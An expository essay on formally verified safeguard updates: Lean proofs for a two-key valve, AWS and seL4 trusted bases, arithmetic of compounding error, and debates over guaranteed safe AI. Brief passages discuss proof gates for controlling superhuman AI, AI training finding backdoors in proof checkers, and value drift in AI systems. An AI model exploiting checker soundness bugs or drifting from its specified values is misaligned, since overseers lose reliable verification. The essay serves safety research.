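# Formal verification of safeguard updates and the part that must be trusted without proof

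## Proof-checked safeguard updates and how their errors add up

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or piece of hardware behaves as a precise written description requires. Programmers have written correctness proofs since at least the 1960s, but for a long time these covered only small programs. Proofs of larger systems came later, including the C compiler CompCert and seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of C. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight in which an autonomous Boeing helicopter, whose mission software ran on seL4, came under deliberate cyber attack in mid-air. The attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect the flight.

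In that helicopter, seL4 served as a safeguard, a technical system meant to prevent a catastrophe. Interlocks, monitors and screening systems are also safeguards. A safeguard that has to work for thousands of years will need updates, because hardware wears out, threats change and people find faults. Each update could break the safeguard. One response is a rule against installing new code until a computer has checked a proof that the code meets its specification, the formal statement of what the system must do.

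Gates of this sort already exist. In the 1990s, Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* described an operating system that publishes a safety policy and runs outside code only after checking an attached proof that the code obeys it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a gate for Cedar, its open-source language for writing access rules. The proofs are written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and according to Lean's account of the project, no new version of Cedar is released unless its formal model, proofs and tests are current. The closest real parallel to a long-lived safeguard is AWS's authorization engine, which decides over a billion times a second whether to grant a request. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how a team spent four years replacing the engine with a proved version, which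 went live in 2024.

A theorem proved this way holds for the real machine only if everything the proof assumes is right. Together, these unproved assumptions make up the trusted base. How much error remains after thousands of checked updates depends on what the trusted base contains and how often someone has to change it.

### A valve with two keys

Suppose an interlock keeps a valve shut unless two people each use a key to open it. The old control code checks for key A and then for key B. Engineers rewrite it to count the keys, perhaps because they expect to add more keys later.

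The specification requires that, for every combination of keys, the code opens the valve only if A and B are both present. The old code, the new code and the theorem take a few lines of Lean.

```lean
def openOld (a b : Bool) : Bool := a && b

def openNew (a b : Bool) : Bool := decide (2 ≤ a.toNat + b.toNat)

theorem two_keys :
    ∀ a b : Bool, openNew a b = true → a = true ∧ b = true := by
  decide
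```

The new code turns each key into a 1 or a 0 and opens the valve when the sum reaches two. The theorem is that this code meets the specification. The last word is an instruction to build a proof by working through all four combinations. The result is a proof in a formal language, and it becomes a machine-checked proof once a program, the proof checker, has checked every step. The checker's trusted core is called the kernel. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, put Lean's reference kernel at about 8,000 lines.

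If an engineer typed 1 instead of 2, either key A or key B alone would open the valve. The theorem would then be false, and a sound checker would reject any attempted proof of it. If the code and proof are correct, the checker accepts the proof, a compiler translates the code into machine instructions, and a technician loads them.

| Step | In the valve example | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|
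| Specification | The valve opens only if A and B are present | That this is the rule the plant needs, and that "present" has its intended meaning |
| New code | The count must reach two | Nothing: the proof covers it |
| Proof | Four combinations, each worked out | Nothing: a wrong proof fails the check |
| Verdict | The checker accepts | The logic, the kernel, the computer that ran it, and the match between the checked theorem and the approved rule |
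| Installation | A compiler translates the code and a technician loads it | The compiler, the libraries, and whatever ties the loaded file to the proved one |
| Operation | Switches report the keys and a motor moves the valve | The processor, switches, wiring and motor, and the people who hold the keys |

The method saves effort because of the two "nothing" rows. If the checker is sound, it does not matter who or what wrote the code and the proof. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) gives a small demonstration. He wrote a simple three-line program and asked an AI system for a faster version with a proof that both compute the same result. It returned 70 lines of code and proof, which he did not have to accept on trust.

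His example also points to a gap in the valve theorem. Code that never opens the valve provably satisfies "only if A and B are present", but it is dangerous if the valve sometimes has to vent pressure. The engineers could close the gap by using the old program as the specification and proving that `openNew` agrees with `openOld` on all four combinations, though they would still be trusting the old program to be right.

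The verdict depends on more than the kernel. In the most careful procedure described in Lean's reference manual, a person writes the theorem in a trusted file, a sandbox isolates the build, and more than one checker examines the proof. According to the manual, even this procedure assumes that the logic is sound, the sandbox and the surrounding tool work, no single bug affects all the checkers, and the theorem is stated correctly. A soundness bug, which lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement, could allow the mistyped valve code to pass.

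Installing a verified program adds to what must be trusted. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a proof about a Lean program requires trust only in the kernel, but applying the result to the compiled program also requires trust in the compiler. The AWS engineers wrote their engine in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and built their own compiler from Dafny to Java. They found multiple bugs in that compiler through random testing and fixed them. Their proofs also assume 1,557 lines of axioms that they wrote about the behaviour of Java's libraries, compared with 2,751 lines of proved implementation. Cedar's weak point is the link between its 1,700-line Lean model, which the proofs cover, and its production code, which is 15,700 lines of Rust. That link consists of comparison tests, 100 million a night by Freer and Subramanian's figures.

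Engineers can shrink the trusted base by checking the compiled kernel directly, as the seL4 team does on some processors, so that they no longer have to trust the compiler and linker. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they must still trust, including about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, 1,200 lines of boot code, and hardware that works as the formal model predicts. The last item is an environment assumption, a statement about the machine, its users or the physical world that a proof takes as given. According to the same page, these assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than the proof checker, and some assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

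Even a checker that has been proved correct relies on parts that must be trusted without proof. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) presents a verified proof checker that runs inside the Linux kernel and helps decide which extensions may load. The paper lists six trusted parts: the component that formulates the question for the checker, the formal meaning given to machine arithmetic, the model of the C language, the description of the kernel's interfaces, the program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. The guarantee also depends on Lean's own kernel and the processor, which the paper does not list.

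### What an update can change

How much a proof establishes about an update depends on whether the update brings new code under an unchanged specification, changes the specification, or replaces part of the trusted base.

The counting version of the valve code is new code under an unchanged specification, which is the case where a proof is strongest. The AWS team made several such changes while trialling its engine, removing redundant computations and avoiding needless copying of data. It proved each change against the existing specification and never observed a difference in correctness that came from an optimization. The code can still fail in ways the specification doesn't cover. For example, the theorem would still hold if the counting code took a minute to respond.

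Now suppose the plant adds a third key, C, and any two of the three may open the valve. This changes the specification, and the old theorem becomes false by design, because A and C can open the valve without B. The engineers can still prove that whenever C is absent, the new rule and the old one give the same answer. Chakarov and colleagues describe the same discipline for new features at AWS, with one proof that the new specification is backward compatible with the old, and then another that the code satisfies the new one. They also proved 52 general facts about their specification, for instance that a single "deny" in any policy overrides every "allow". Proofs like these catch accidental changes, but they can't show whether adding a third key was a good idea. Freer and Subramanian call this gap specification risk, and de Moura likewise leaves it to humans to read the formal statement and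 confirm that it matches what they meant.

The remaining case is base replacement, a change to the trusted base itself, such as a new checker, logic, processor or signature scheme. The valve code can stay exactly the same, but every earlier proof now depends on something different. Cedar's move from Dafny to Lean is an example. Cedar (2023) proposed moving about 6,000 lines of formal models, along with their proofs, because Lean suited the harder proofs better. The plan was to port each model, test it against the production code, then port its proofs, and to maintain both versions until the work was complete. Confidence in the new base came from this overlap and comparison, since the old base supplied no theorem that Lean was sound. A proof can cover part of such a change, as when someone verifies a new compiler or checker, but a checker has to accept that proof too, and that checker has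 its own trusted base.

A routine upgrade can also replace the base. Up to version 4.28.0, Lean recorded trust in compiled calculations under one general axiom. From 4.29.0, its standard tools for such calculations introduce a separate axiom for each one. This seems like an improvement because readers can see exactly which calculations a theorem relies on, but it also changed what they can infer about compiled code from the statement "this theorem has only the usual axioms".

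A proof gate can also err by rejecting good updates. At AWS, most changes to code or environment broke at least one existing proof, often for reasons unrelated to the change, and deployments slipped by up to 14 days. If the gate rejects an update to the valve's code, the old code keeps running, which is harmless unless the old code is faulty.

### How small errors compound

The per-update error, p, is the chance that a given update introduces a new fault that passes the proof check. For now, we count every such fault as fatal.

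*On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe* (2026) gives the general form. The hazard at a given step is the chance of catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. To survive a run of steps, a system must survive each in turn, so the chance of surviving them all is the product of one minus each hazard. If the hazard is p at every update, the chance of surviving N updates is

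(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᴺᵖ

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. The expected number of faulty updates is Np, and survival is likely only if Np is well below one.

One update every two years for 10,000 years makes N = 5,000.

| Per-update error p | Expected faulty updates | Survival | Total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
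| 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 61% | 39% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 99% | 1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.005 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

An error rate of one in a thousand makes failure almost certain over this span. To keep the total chance of failure below 1%, p has to be about 2 × 10⁻⁶, or one bad update in 500,000. The inputs here are illustrative, but no valve will ever have that many updates, so nobody could confirm the figure by counting failures at that valve. Estimating such a p is a separate difficulty, for which reliability researchers use the probability of imperfection, the degree of belief that software contains any fault that could ever make it fail. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) covers the case closest to this one, a replacement that people think is better than its predecessor.

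*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) draws a harsher conclusion from the same arithmetic. Any small risk of ruin becomes a certainty if repeated often enough, so the paper argues that people should treat every genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. In its example of a one-in-10,000 risk, the chance of ruin passes 63% after 10,000 exposures and 99% after about 46,000. The reasoning is correct for endless repetition. Over 5,000 updates, though, treating every such risk as inevitable ignores the difference between a per-update risk of 10⁻³, which makes loss nearly certain, and one of 10⁻⁶, which gives a one-in-200 chance of loss.

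The error also doesn't have to stay constant. Eubanks (2008) shows in *Survival Strategies* that a subject can have a positive chance of lasting forever if its risk per period falls fast enough. In his simplest case, the risk is multiplied by a fixed ratio b each period, so the total risk over an infinite future equals that of 1/(1 − b) periods at the starting level. With b = 0.6, that is two and a half periods. For the valve, suppose the first update has an error of 10⁻⁴ and each later one is a tenth of a percent less risky than the one before (b = 0.999). The total risk then equals that of about 1,000 updates at the starting level, and the chance of failure over 10,000 years is about 9.5%, compared with 39% for a constant error. It barely rises after that, however long the valve lasts. But engineers would have to make each update slightly less risky than the last, 5,000 times in a row,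 and a single century of careless work would undo much of the reduction in risk.

### Faults that every update shares

The formula uses the same known p for every update. Suppose instead that the valve's engineers are unsure of p and think it equally likely to be 0 or 2 × 10⁻⁴. The average is still 10⁻⁴, but the total failure probability drops from 39% to about 32%, because the faults are concentrated in the case where p is higher.

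The extreme case of that bunching is a standing error, a fault in the trusted base that every update relying on it shares. Soundness bugs are of this kind. While formalizing the unverified Linux checker that Keel replaces, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs, including proof steps that the program accepted without checking, and showed that forged proofs could get unsafe code past it. Such a bug is present for all the updates or for none. If the chance of one is q = 10⁻³, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the total probability of failure over the life of the base. Counting it as an independent risk in each of 5,000 updates would wrongly give 99%.

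Shared faults also weaken redundancy. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or mistake defeats several supposedly independent protections together. Eubanks illustrates this with stored data. If you start with one disk that has a 50% chance of failing in any year, add another each year and rebuild the broken ones, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever. Any constant yearly chance of an event that destroys every disk at once reduces that to zero. Using two proof checkers likewise helps against bugs that only one of them has, but not against an error in the logic that both implement.

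Suppose the valve goes through B successive bases over its life, each with an independent chance q of a standing error. It survives if all B bases and all N updates are sound, so

total failure = 1 − (1 − q)ᴮ (1 − p)ᴺ

If q = 10⁻³ and p = 10⁻⁶, again as illustrative values, the total failure probability with a single base for the whole 10,000 years is about 0.6%. With a new base each century, B = 100 and the total rises to about 10%. Nearly all of that comes from the bases, since perfect updates (p = 0) would only lower it to about 9.5%. To get back under 1% with a hundred bases, engineers would have to reduce q to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, one-twentieth of its original value.

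That is a reason to replace the base rarely, if the plant has the choice. Whether it does, over millennia, depends on how long processors, logics and signature schemes last. The formula is also pessimistic in counting every flaw as fatal, because a soundness bug does harm only when a proof relies on it. Honest engineers might go centuries without writing such a proof by accident, but automated search is more likely to find one. De Moura quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward, is very good at finding backdoors in proof systems.

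### Finding a fault before it matters

A fault in the valve code does harm only when someone tries to open the valve with one key and succeeds. If people find the fault first and go back to the earlier version, the safeguard survives. If d is the chance that they do, the fatal part of the per-update error is p(1 − d), and the fatal part of the standing error is q(1 − d).

With d = 0.9, an error rate of 10⁻⁴ per update is effectively 10⁻⁵, and the total probability of failure over 5,000 updates falls from 39% to about 5%. In the hundred-base case, applying the same d to both errors reduces the total probability of failure from 10% to about 1%.

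d is the probability that a fault is discovered before the safeguard is needed. If discovery and need both occur at random, at steady rates, the chance that need comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Suppose someone tries the valve with a single key once in 50 years on average, and regular drills would expose the fault after six months on average. The rates are 0.02 and 2 a year, so the dangerous attempt comes first about 1% of the time and d is 0.99. If the drills lapse and a fault takes 50 years on average to surface, d falls to 0.5.

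AWS had nearly ideal conditions for discovering errors. Throughout 2023 its engineers ran the new engine beside the old one on live requests, starting with 0.1% of them and working up to all. They found seven mismatches, all caused by inaccuracies or gaps in the specification rather than by the proofs or tools. In one case the engineers had dropped milliseconds from dates to keep the proofs simple, reasonably assuming that nobody needed them, but this made the new engine's answers differ from the old one's. The eighth and last trial version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests.

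A valve that people open twice a decade will never produce such a record, so its engineers would have to estimate d from drills and simulated requests. Comparison also misses faults that the old and new versions share. If a defective processor runs both versions, or both sets of engineers misread a rule in the same way, there is no mismatch to detect. Standing errors are often of this sort, so it is safer to assume a lower d for them. If people catch 90% of update faults in time but only half of base faults, total failure in the hundred-base case is about 5%.

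An update can be reversed only if the old version is kept usable. After launch, AWS kept the old engine running in the background for a month, saw no differences, and switched it off. Going back to earlier valve code requires a saved copy of that code and a way to load it. Going back to an earlier base is harder, because someone must keep the old processor working, along with the old checker and people who understand it, for as long as a fault in the new base might take to appear.

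## The view that proof and redundancy can make the error negligible

An optimist would reply to the valve's arithmetic that engineers can make both the per-update error and the standing error so small that even 5,000 updates hardly matter. The argument draws on computer scientists who work on proof-checked code, on two programmes in AI safety, and on an essay about how long institutions could last. Put together, it has five steps:

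1. A proof covers every input, including those no tester would think of.
2. Proofs can be hard to find but are easy to check, so the checker can be small enough for people to get it right.
3. The gate demands a proof of the same property at every update, so no update can lose that property by accident.
4. Independently written checkers catch one another's faults.
5. Digital error correction removes the random faults of the machines that store the proofs and run the code.

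Proof at every update is meant to bring down the per-update error, and small, independent checkers are meant to bring down the standing error.

### Code that carries its own proof

The valve has only four combinations of keys, so a proof can check each one. Most programs have far too many possible inputs to check this way. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) shows how a short proof can still cover them all, using an assembly-language routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the program returns to the start of its loop. Here the invariant is that one register holds a well-formed list and another holds an integer. To cover lists of every length, the proof only has to show that the invariant is true when the loop begins, that each pass keeps it true, and that the result is an integer when the loop ends.

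Proof-carrying code, which Necula and Lee first proposed for operating systems, sends a proof like this along with the program. For the valve, it would work as follows:

1. The plant publishes a safety policy. It sets out what the code may do, what will be true when the code starts, and what must be true when it finishes.
2. The supplier of an update compiles the code and derives a logical formula from it, the verification condition. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
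3. The supplier proves the formula and sends the proof with the code.
4. The plant's computer derives the formula again from the code that arrived and checks the proof against it. If the proof is valid, the computer loads the code, which can then run any number of times without further checks.

The receiver derives the formula itself, so anyone who alters the code on the way usually changes the formula too, and the old proof no longer fits. Necula points out that if the proof still fits, the altered code is also safe. The receiver therefore doesn't need a cryptographic signature or an outside authority to vouch for the code. That is attractive over millennia, since signature schemes become outdated and authorities disappear. By Necula's account, the receiver has to trust only the soundness of its own policy and the program that validates the proof.

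The guarantee covers only what the policy requires. In the list example, the policy required the result to be an integer, so a routine that always returned zero would have passed.

### Small checkers, and several of them

Finding a proof can be very hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, but checking one only requires going through it step by step. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics. The checker is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People can read a program of that size in an afternoon, even if the proofs it checks are too long for anyone to follow.

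So engineers can hand the search for proofs to AI systems they don't trust. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) applies this approach to production cryptographic code written in Rust. Automatic tools translated the code into Lean, AI provers found the proofs, and Lean's kernel checked every one, so a mistake by an AI prover could not cause a false theorem to be accepted. But the theorems are about the translated code, so the translation tools become part of the trusted base.

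AI also shortens the search for a proof. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports an AI-assisted verification of the borrow checker for the Move programming language, the component that guards against unsafe sharing of data. The verification took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. A rule that requires a proof for every update is much easier to follow if proofs can be produced quickly.

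Lean's kernel, at about 8,000 lines, is far larger than the Metamath checker, and a kernel of any size can contain a soundness bug. De Moura's answer in March 2026 was to keep the kernel small enough for other people to write independent versions. If several of these check each proof, a false proof is accepted only if they all miss the error, which is more likely if the versions share faults.

### A ratchet for specifications

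The usual objection to formal verification is that the specification may be wrong. Metzger (2016), in *Formal Verification*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, accepts this but argues that verification works like a ratchet. He says that a fault cannot return once engineers have corrected the specification and proved the code against it, whereas with ordinary testing a fixed fault can reappear. His evidence is CompCert, the verified C compiler, in which users had found two bugs by his count. One was actually in a Linux header file, and the other was in a feature that the team had not yet formalized. The team then formalized that feature and fixed the bug.

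If Metzger is right, the per-update error should fall over time. But a later edit to the specification can reintroduce an old fault. Old faults stay fixed only if people keep every correction, or prove that each new specification still implies the old one wherever it should.

### Error correction over millions of years

Proofs and checkers also have to survive on hardware that decays. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed statements of values without loss, and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions of years and perhaps trillions. One of their examples is an institution that enforces a permanent ban on certain weapons, which resembles a safeguard.

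Supporters of this view start with data storage. When the same data is kept in several copies, the chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies, and more efficient error-correcting codes give the same protection in less space. Engineers can also protect computation by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. Copies in distant places protect against fires and earthquakes.

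These methods assume that errors are independent. Finnveden and colleagues think this is reasonable for small hardware faults but not for larger events, since a meteor that hits a computer affects every bit at once. They conclude that if the copies are spread across the Earth, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

Error correction also can't prevent changes that result from processing data correctly. An AI system that learns about the world might gradually come to hold different values, even if it stores every bit and executes every program correctly. To counter this, the essay proposes resetting systems often to a well-tested state, having systems that have changed less supervise the others, and putting important decisions to several copies with different histories.

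The valve's code doesn't learn, but its engineers may change its specification as they learn. Suppose they revise it once a century, each time for good reasons, and store every version perfectly. After 10,000 years, the valve could be following a rule that its original builders would have rejected, even though the error-correcting codes had no errors to correct. The closest equivalent to a reset would be to keep the original specification and require the engineers to justify every departure from it.

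The essay relies on testing rather than proof, and it concedes that testing leaves a gap. A system could behave badly only on inputs that are too hard for testers to produce, such as the factors of a very large number. The essay suggests supervision and tools for inspecting a system's internal workings. A proof would cover every input, including the hard ones, so it fills the gap directly where engineers can get one.

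Finnveden and colleagues regard their arguments about storage and outside threats as solid. They are less sure about drift, because they can't show that they have identified every source of it. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by halting all change. A safeguard that has to keep up with new threats can't stop changing unless the threats do too.

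### Proof as a condition for running code

Tegmark and Omohundro would build the proof gate into hardware. Their design is meant to control AI that surpasses humans, but much of it would suit the valve. A processor would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met the processor's specification. Secure devices, which they call provable contracts, would check that a formal rule was met before a machine such as a drone or a DNA synthesizer could act. "Meta-contracts" would govern changes to those rules, for instance by setting a voting procedure for updates. AI systems could write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

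Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. They argue that any computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may well find it. This reasoning applies to a mathematical model of the computer. For the physical device, they list provably compliant hardware and formal models of tamper detection among the unsolved problems. They also accept that an adversary who uses enough energy can probably destroy any hardware.

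Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that a system is safe once its risks or capabilities pass some threshold. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, relative to the world model.

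One of their examples is a screening system for DNA synthesis. Its specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and its world model has to relate molecular structure to disease. Unlike a valve that counts keys, this safeguard depends on biology, so it can be proved correct and still accept a dangerous sequence if the biology in its world model is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for that risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a system proved safe relative to it will be safe in reality with probability at least

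(1 − ε)ⁿ

This has the same form as the valve's survival formula, except that errors in the world model replace faulty updates, so ε has to be as small as p had to be.

Some critics think the world is too complex for any world model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. To limit the risk from errors in the model, they suggest that operators could approve a system for a fixed period, after which it would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passed verification again. A monitor would check for signs that the world model was wrong, and a trustworthy backup would be ready to take over.

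They expect the cost per system to fall, because later systems can reuse the specifications and methods developed for earlier ones. That would help a safeguard that needs thousands of updates.

### What the two programmes have done since

Tegmark has concentrated on getting AI to write verified software. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a toy case in which he and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers. An automated tool converted the method the network had learned into a Python program, and they proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. In a later talk with the same title, Tegmark (2025) argues that people should use the most powerful neural networks to discover such methods, then deploy the verified software instead of the networks.

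*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well general-purpose language models could, by September 2025, write code from a formal specification and prove it correct. The researchers assembled 12,504 specifications and allowed five attempts at most tasks. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing code correct in Dafny, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When the researchers inspected a sample of the specifications by hand, they found a few that trivial programs could satisfy, just as a valve that never opens satisfies the two-key rule.

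In a larger test, Signal, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO are trying to verify the protocol behind the Signal messaging app, along with its Rust implementation. In June 2026 Lean FRO still described the project as a moonshot.

The guaranteed safe approach gained some official standing when *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) included it among its research areas. Its main funded programme, however, has changed course. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled a round of funding for specialised AI and put more effort into verification tools because general-purpose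 models had improved faster than he expected. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

Nora Ammann, his successor, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million out of training AI models and into tools. Because timely international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely, the programme aims instead to make society more resilient. It will start with cybersecurity, where Ammann sees an urgent need and an unusually good chance to extend what verification can do. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the pace of progress had also disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available.

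The programme has thus expanded its work on proof while largely giving up on proof as a general condition for deploying AI. This change matters less for a single safeguard, because a plant can adopt a proof gate for its valve without anyone else's agreement. The new tools could help, because Ammann wants a shared store of formal work that can accept a change only if it comes with a valid proof. She expects that as proof scales up, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit.

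### What the optimistic case depends on

For the remaining error to be negligible over thousands of years, all of the following would have to be true:

- The specification expresses what people need, and continues to do so as they revise it.
- The proof covers every part of the safeguard that could cause a catastrophe, or the parts it leaves out are reliable enough without it.
- The logic is sound, and the checkers don't share a soundness bug.
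- Hardware faults are random and independent, so that no single defect or event affects every copy.
- The environment assumptions remain true as the plant and the world around it change.
- People keep refusing updates that lack a valid proof.
- Engineers can either keep the trusted base unchanged or replace it without adding much risk each time.

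## The view that some error always stays outside the proof

Most of the conditions just listed concern machines, people or the physical world, and critics of verification argue that no proof can settle such things. A program runs on a physical machine, but a proof is about a mathematical description of that machine. Nobody has complete rules and measurements for the world a safeguard acts on. Any argument for safety, including a proof, may also contain a mistake that its own conclusion doesn't allow for. These three arguments support different conclusions about how small the remaining error can get.

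### A proof about a model of the machine

The valve theorem is about two true-or-false values, while the valve itself has switches, voltages and a motor. The philosopher James Fetzer based a general objection on this difference. In *Program verification* (1988), he argued that people can establish facts about an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure. A running program is a physical cause with physical effects, and he held that no method could ever give a completely reliable guarantee of what it will do.

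He was attacking a claim that Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, had really made. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes Hoare as writing that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it. Taken literally, that is false for a program controlling a valve with a loose wire, because the fault can't be deduced from the program's text.

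Ten researchers complained to the journal in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article irresponsible and dangerous, and said he had cited nobody who claimed an absolute guarantee for programs on real hardware. Fetzer replied on the same pages that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made that claim. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive.

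His position was milder than one might expect from the quarrel. In a 1990 online post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, he wrote that proofs do give evidence about a program's performance, that they should be used alongside other methods, and that testing matters more as the stakes rise. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing with him, replied that he found effectively nothing in it to disagree with.

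Barwise reports a reply by Bevier, Smith and Young, who thought the gap between the mathematical model and the physical machine was small once engineers describe the hardware down to its logic gates. They accepted that a physical AND gate doesn't always behave like the mathematical AND, but argued that denying any useful relation between the two would rule out physical science too. Barwise himself sees the gap as the ordinary problem of applied mathematics, where we can rely on a theorem only as far as the evidence shows that its model fits. He thinks the problem is less severe for computers than for most subjects, because people built them and know how they work. He warns against what he calls the Fallacy of Identification, which is continuing to treat the model as the thing itself after the proof is finished.

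Strictly speaking, Fetzer's claim of impossibility is false. Ladkin (2019) gives a short counterexample in *Fetzer*, a mailing-list post. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program on every machine meets it. But that specification places no restriction on the valve. Whether the valve meets a specification that does, such as one that forbids opening with a single key, depends on how the switches and motor behave.

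Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks the argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether, which the seL4 team has not done. Gerwin Klein told him that the team still tests code that the proofs assume to be correct, configurations that they don't cover, timing, integration with other software, and whether the kernel's interface is what people intended. Paulson adds that, unlike a car, which an experienced driver can judge from a short drive, a program can run perfectly until it receives one odd combination of inputs. So the tests check whether the model matches the machine, and the proof covers the combinations that no tester would try.

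In Fetzer's view, then, proof cannot eliminate this kind of error, because no theorem can turn a statement about a motor into a truth of logic. His argument does not establish how large the error is. A plant that has used one type of switch for decades may have excellent evidence for its model, though it will need new evidence when it changes the switch.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had made a different case against verification nine years before Fetzer, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues discuss its proof, rework it and use the result. Even with that scrutiny, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought proofs about programs were too long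 and dull to get such attention, and they predicted that no automatic verifier would ever accept a real program.

Machine checking has answered much of this objection. seL4, CompCert and the AWS authorization engine are working systems with proofs. Nobody has to read the long proofs, because software checks them. People read the checker instead, and because many projects rely on the same small proof-checking kernel, it can attract the kind of shared scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues thought verification could never have.

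They also saw no reason why verifying a changed program should be easier than verifying the original, or why a proof should carry over to a program that differs by one line. AWS's experience partly supports this, since most changes there broke at least one proof. But the engineers repaired the proofs in days rather than years, so the objection now looks like one about the effort updates require.

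Some of their points stand. What people want from a program starts out informal, and the specification is formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other by an informal step that no checker can take for them. De Millo and colleagues add that agreement between a program and its specification is good evidence only if people derived the two independently. If the valve's code and specification disagree about a half-turned key, and the engineers edit the specification to match the code, the proof will succeed whether or not the code was right.

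They also feared that belief in a proof could make a system more dangerous, because designers who think a failure is impossible remove the protections against it. They called this the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified. The equivalent for the valve would be to stop the regular drills because the code has a proof. In the earlier example, a lapse in drills cut the chance of finding a fault in time from 99% to 50%, which makes the fatal share of faults 50 times larger, so a proof would have to remove a lot of faults to make up for the lapse.

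### Rules and measurements that the world does not supply

Some critics of guaranteed safe AI extend the objection to the world outside the computer. They argue that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with complete rules, a prediction needs accurate data about the starting state, and nobody can collect enough for something like a human body. An inspector would also have to confirm that the machine in the room is the one the proof describes.

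Hatfield-Dodds makes a related criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, drawing on experience with Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs. Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people care about, the specification, the code and reality, and sees a substantial gap between each and the next. A world model of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues propose doesn't close the last gap, because its builders still have to show that it matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time listing what could go wrong and why, and estimates that proving a synthesizer's DNA is safe for people would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

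People who side with Tegmark and Omohundro answer that safety seldom needs a complete prediction. Engineers build bridges that last for centuries from approximate models whose range of validity they know. And a proof can sometimes bound what a system does without anyone simulating it. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with speed v and displacement x. Without friction, its energy stays constant:

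E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The first term can't be negative, so the weight never moves further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. We can calculate this limit from the total energy without knowing where the weight started.

That answers the demand for complete data, but the bound still depends on two unproved assumptions: that nobody pushes the weight and that the spring keeps its stiffness, k. After 300 years of rust, k would have to be measured.

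Bridges are a weaker precedent than they seem, because their design rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand. Someone looking for a design that obeyed every rule and still collapsed could probably find one, and a safeguard may be subjected to that kind of search.

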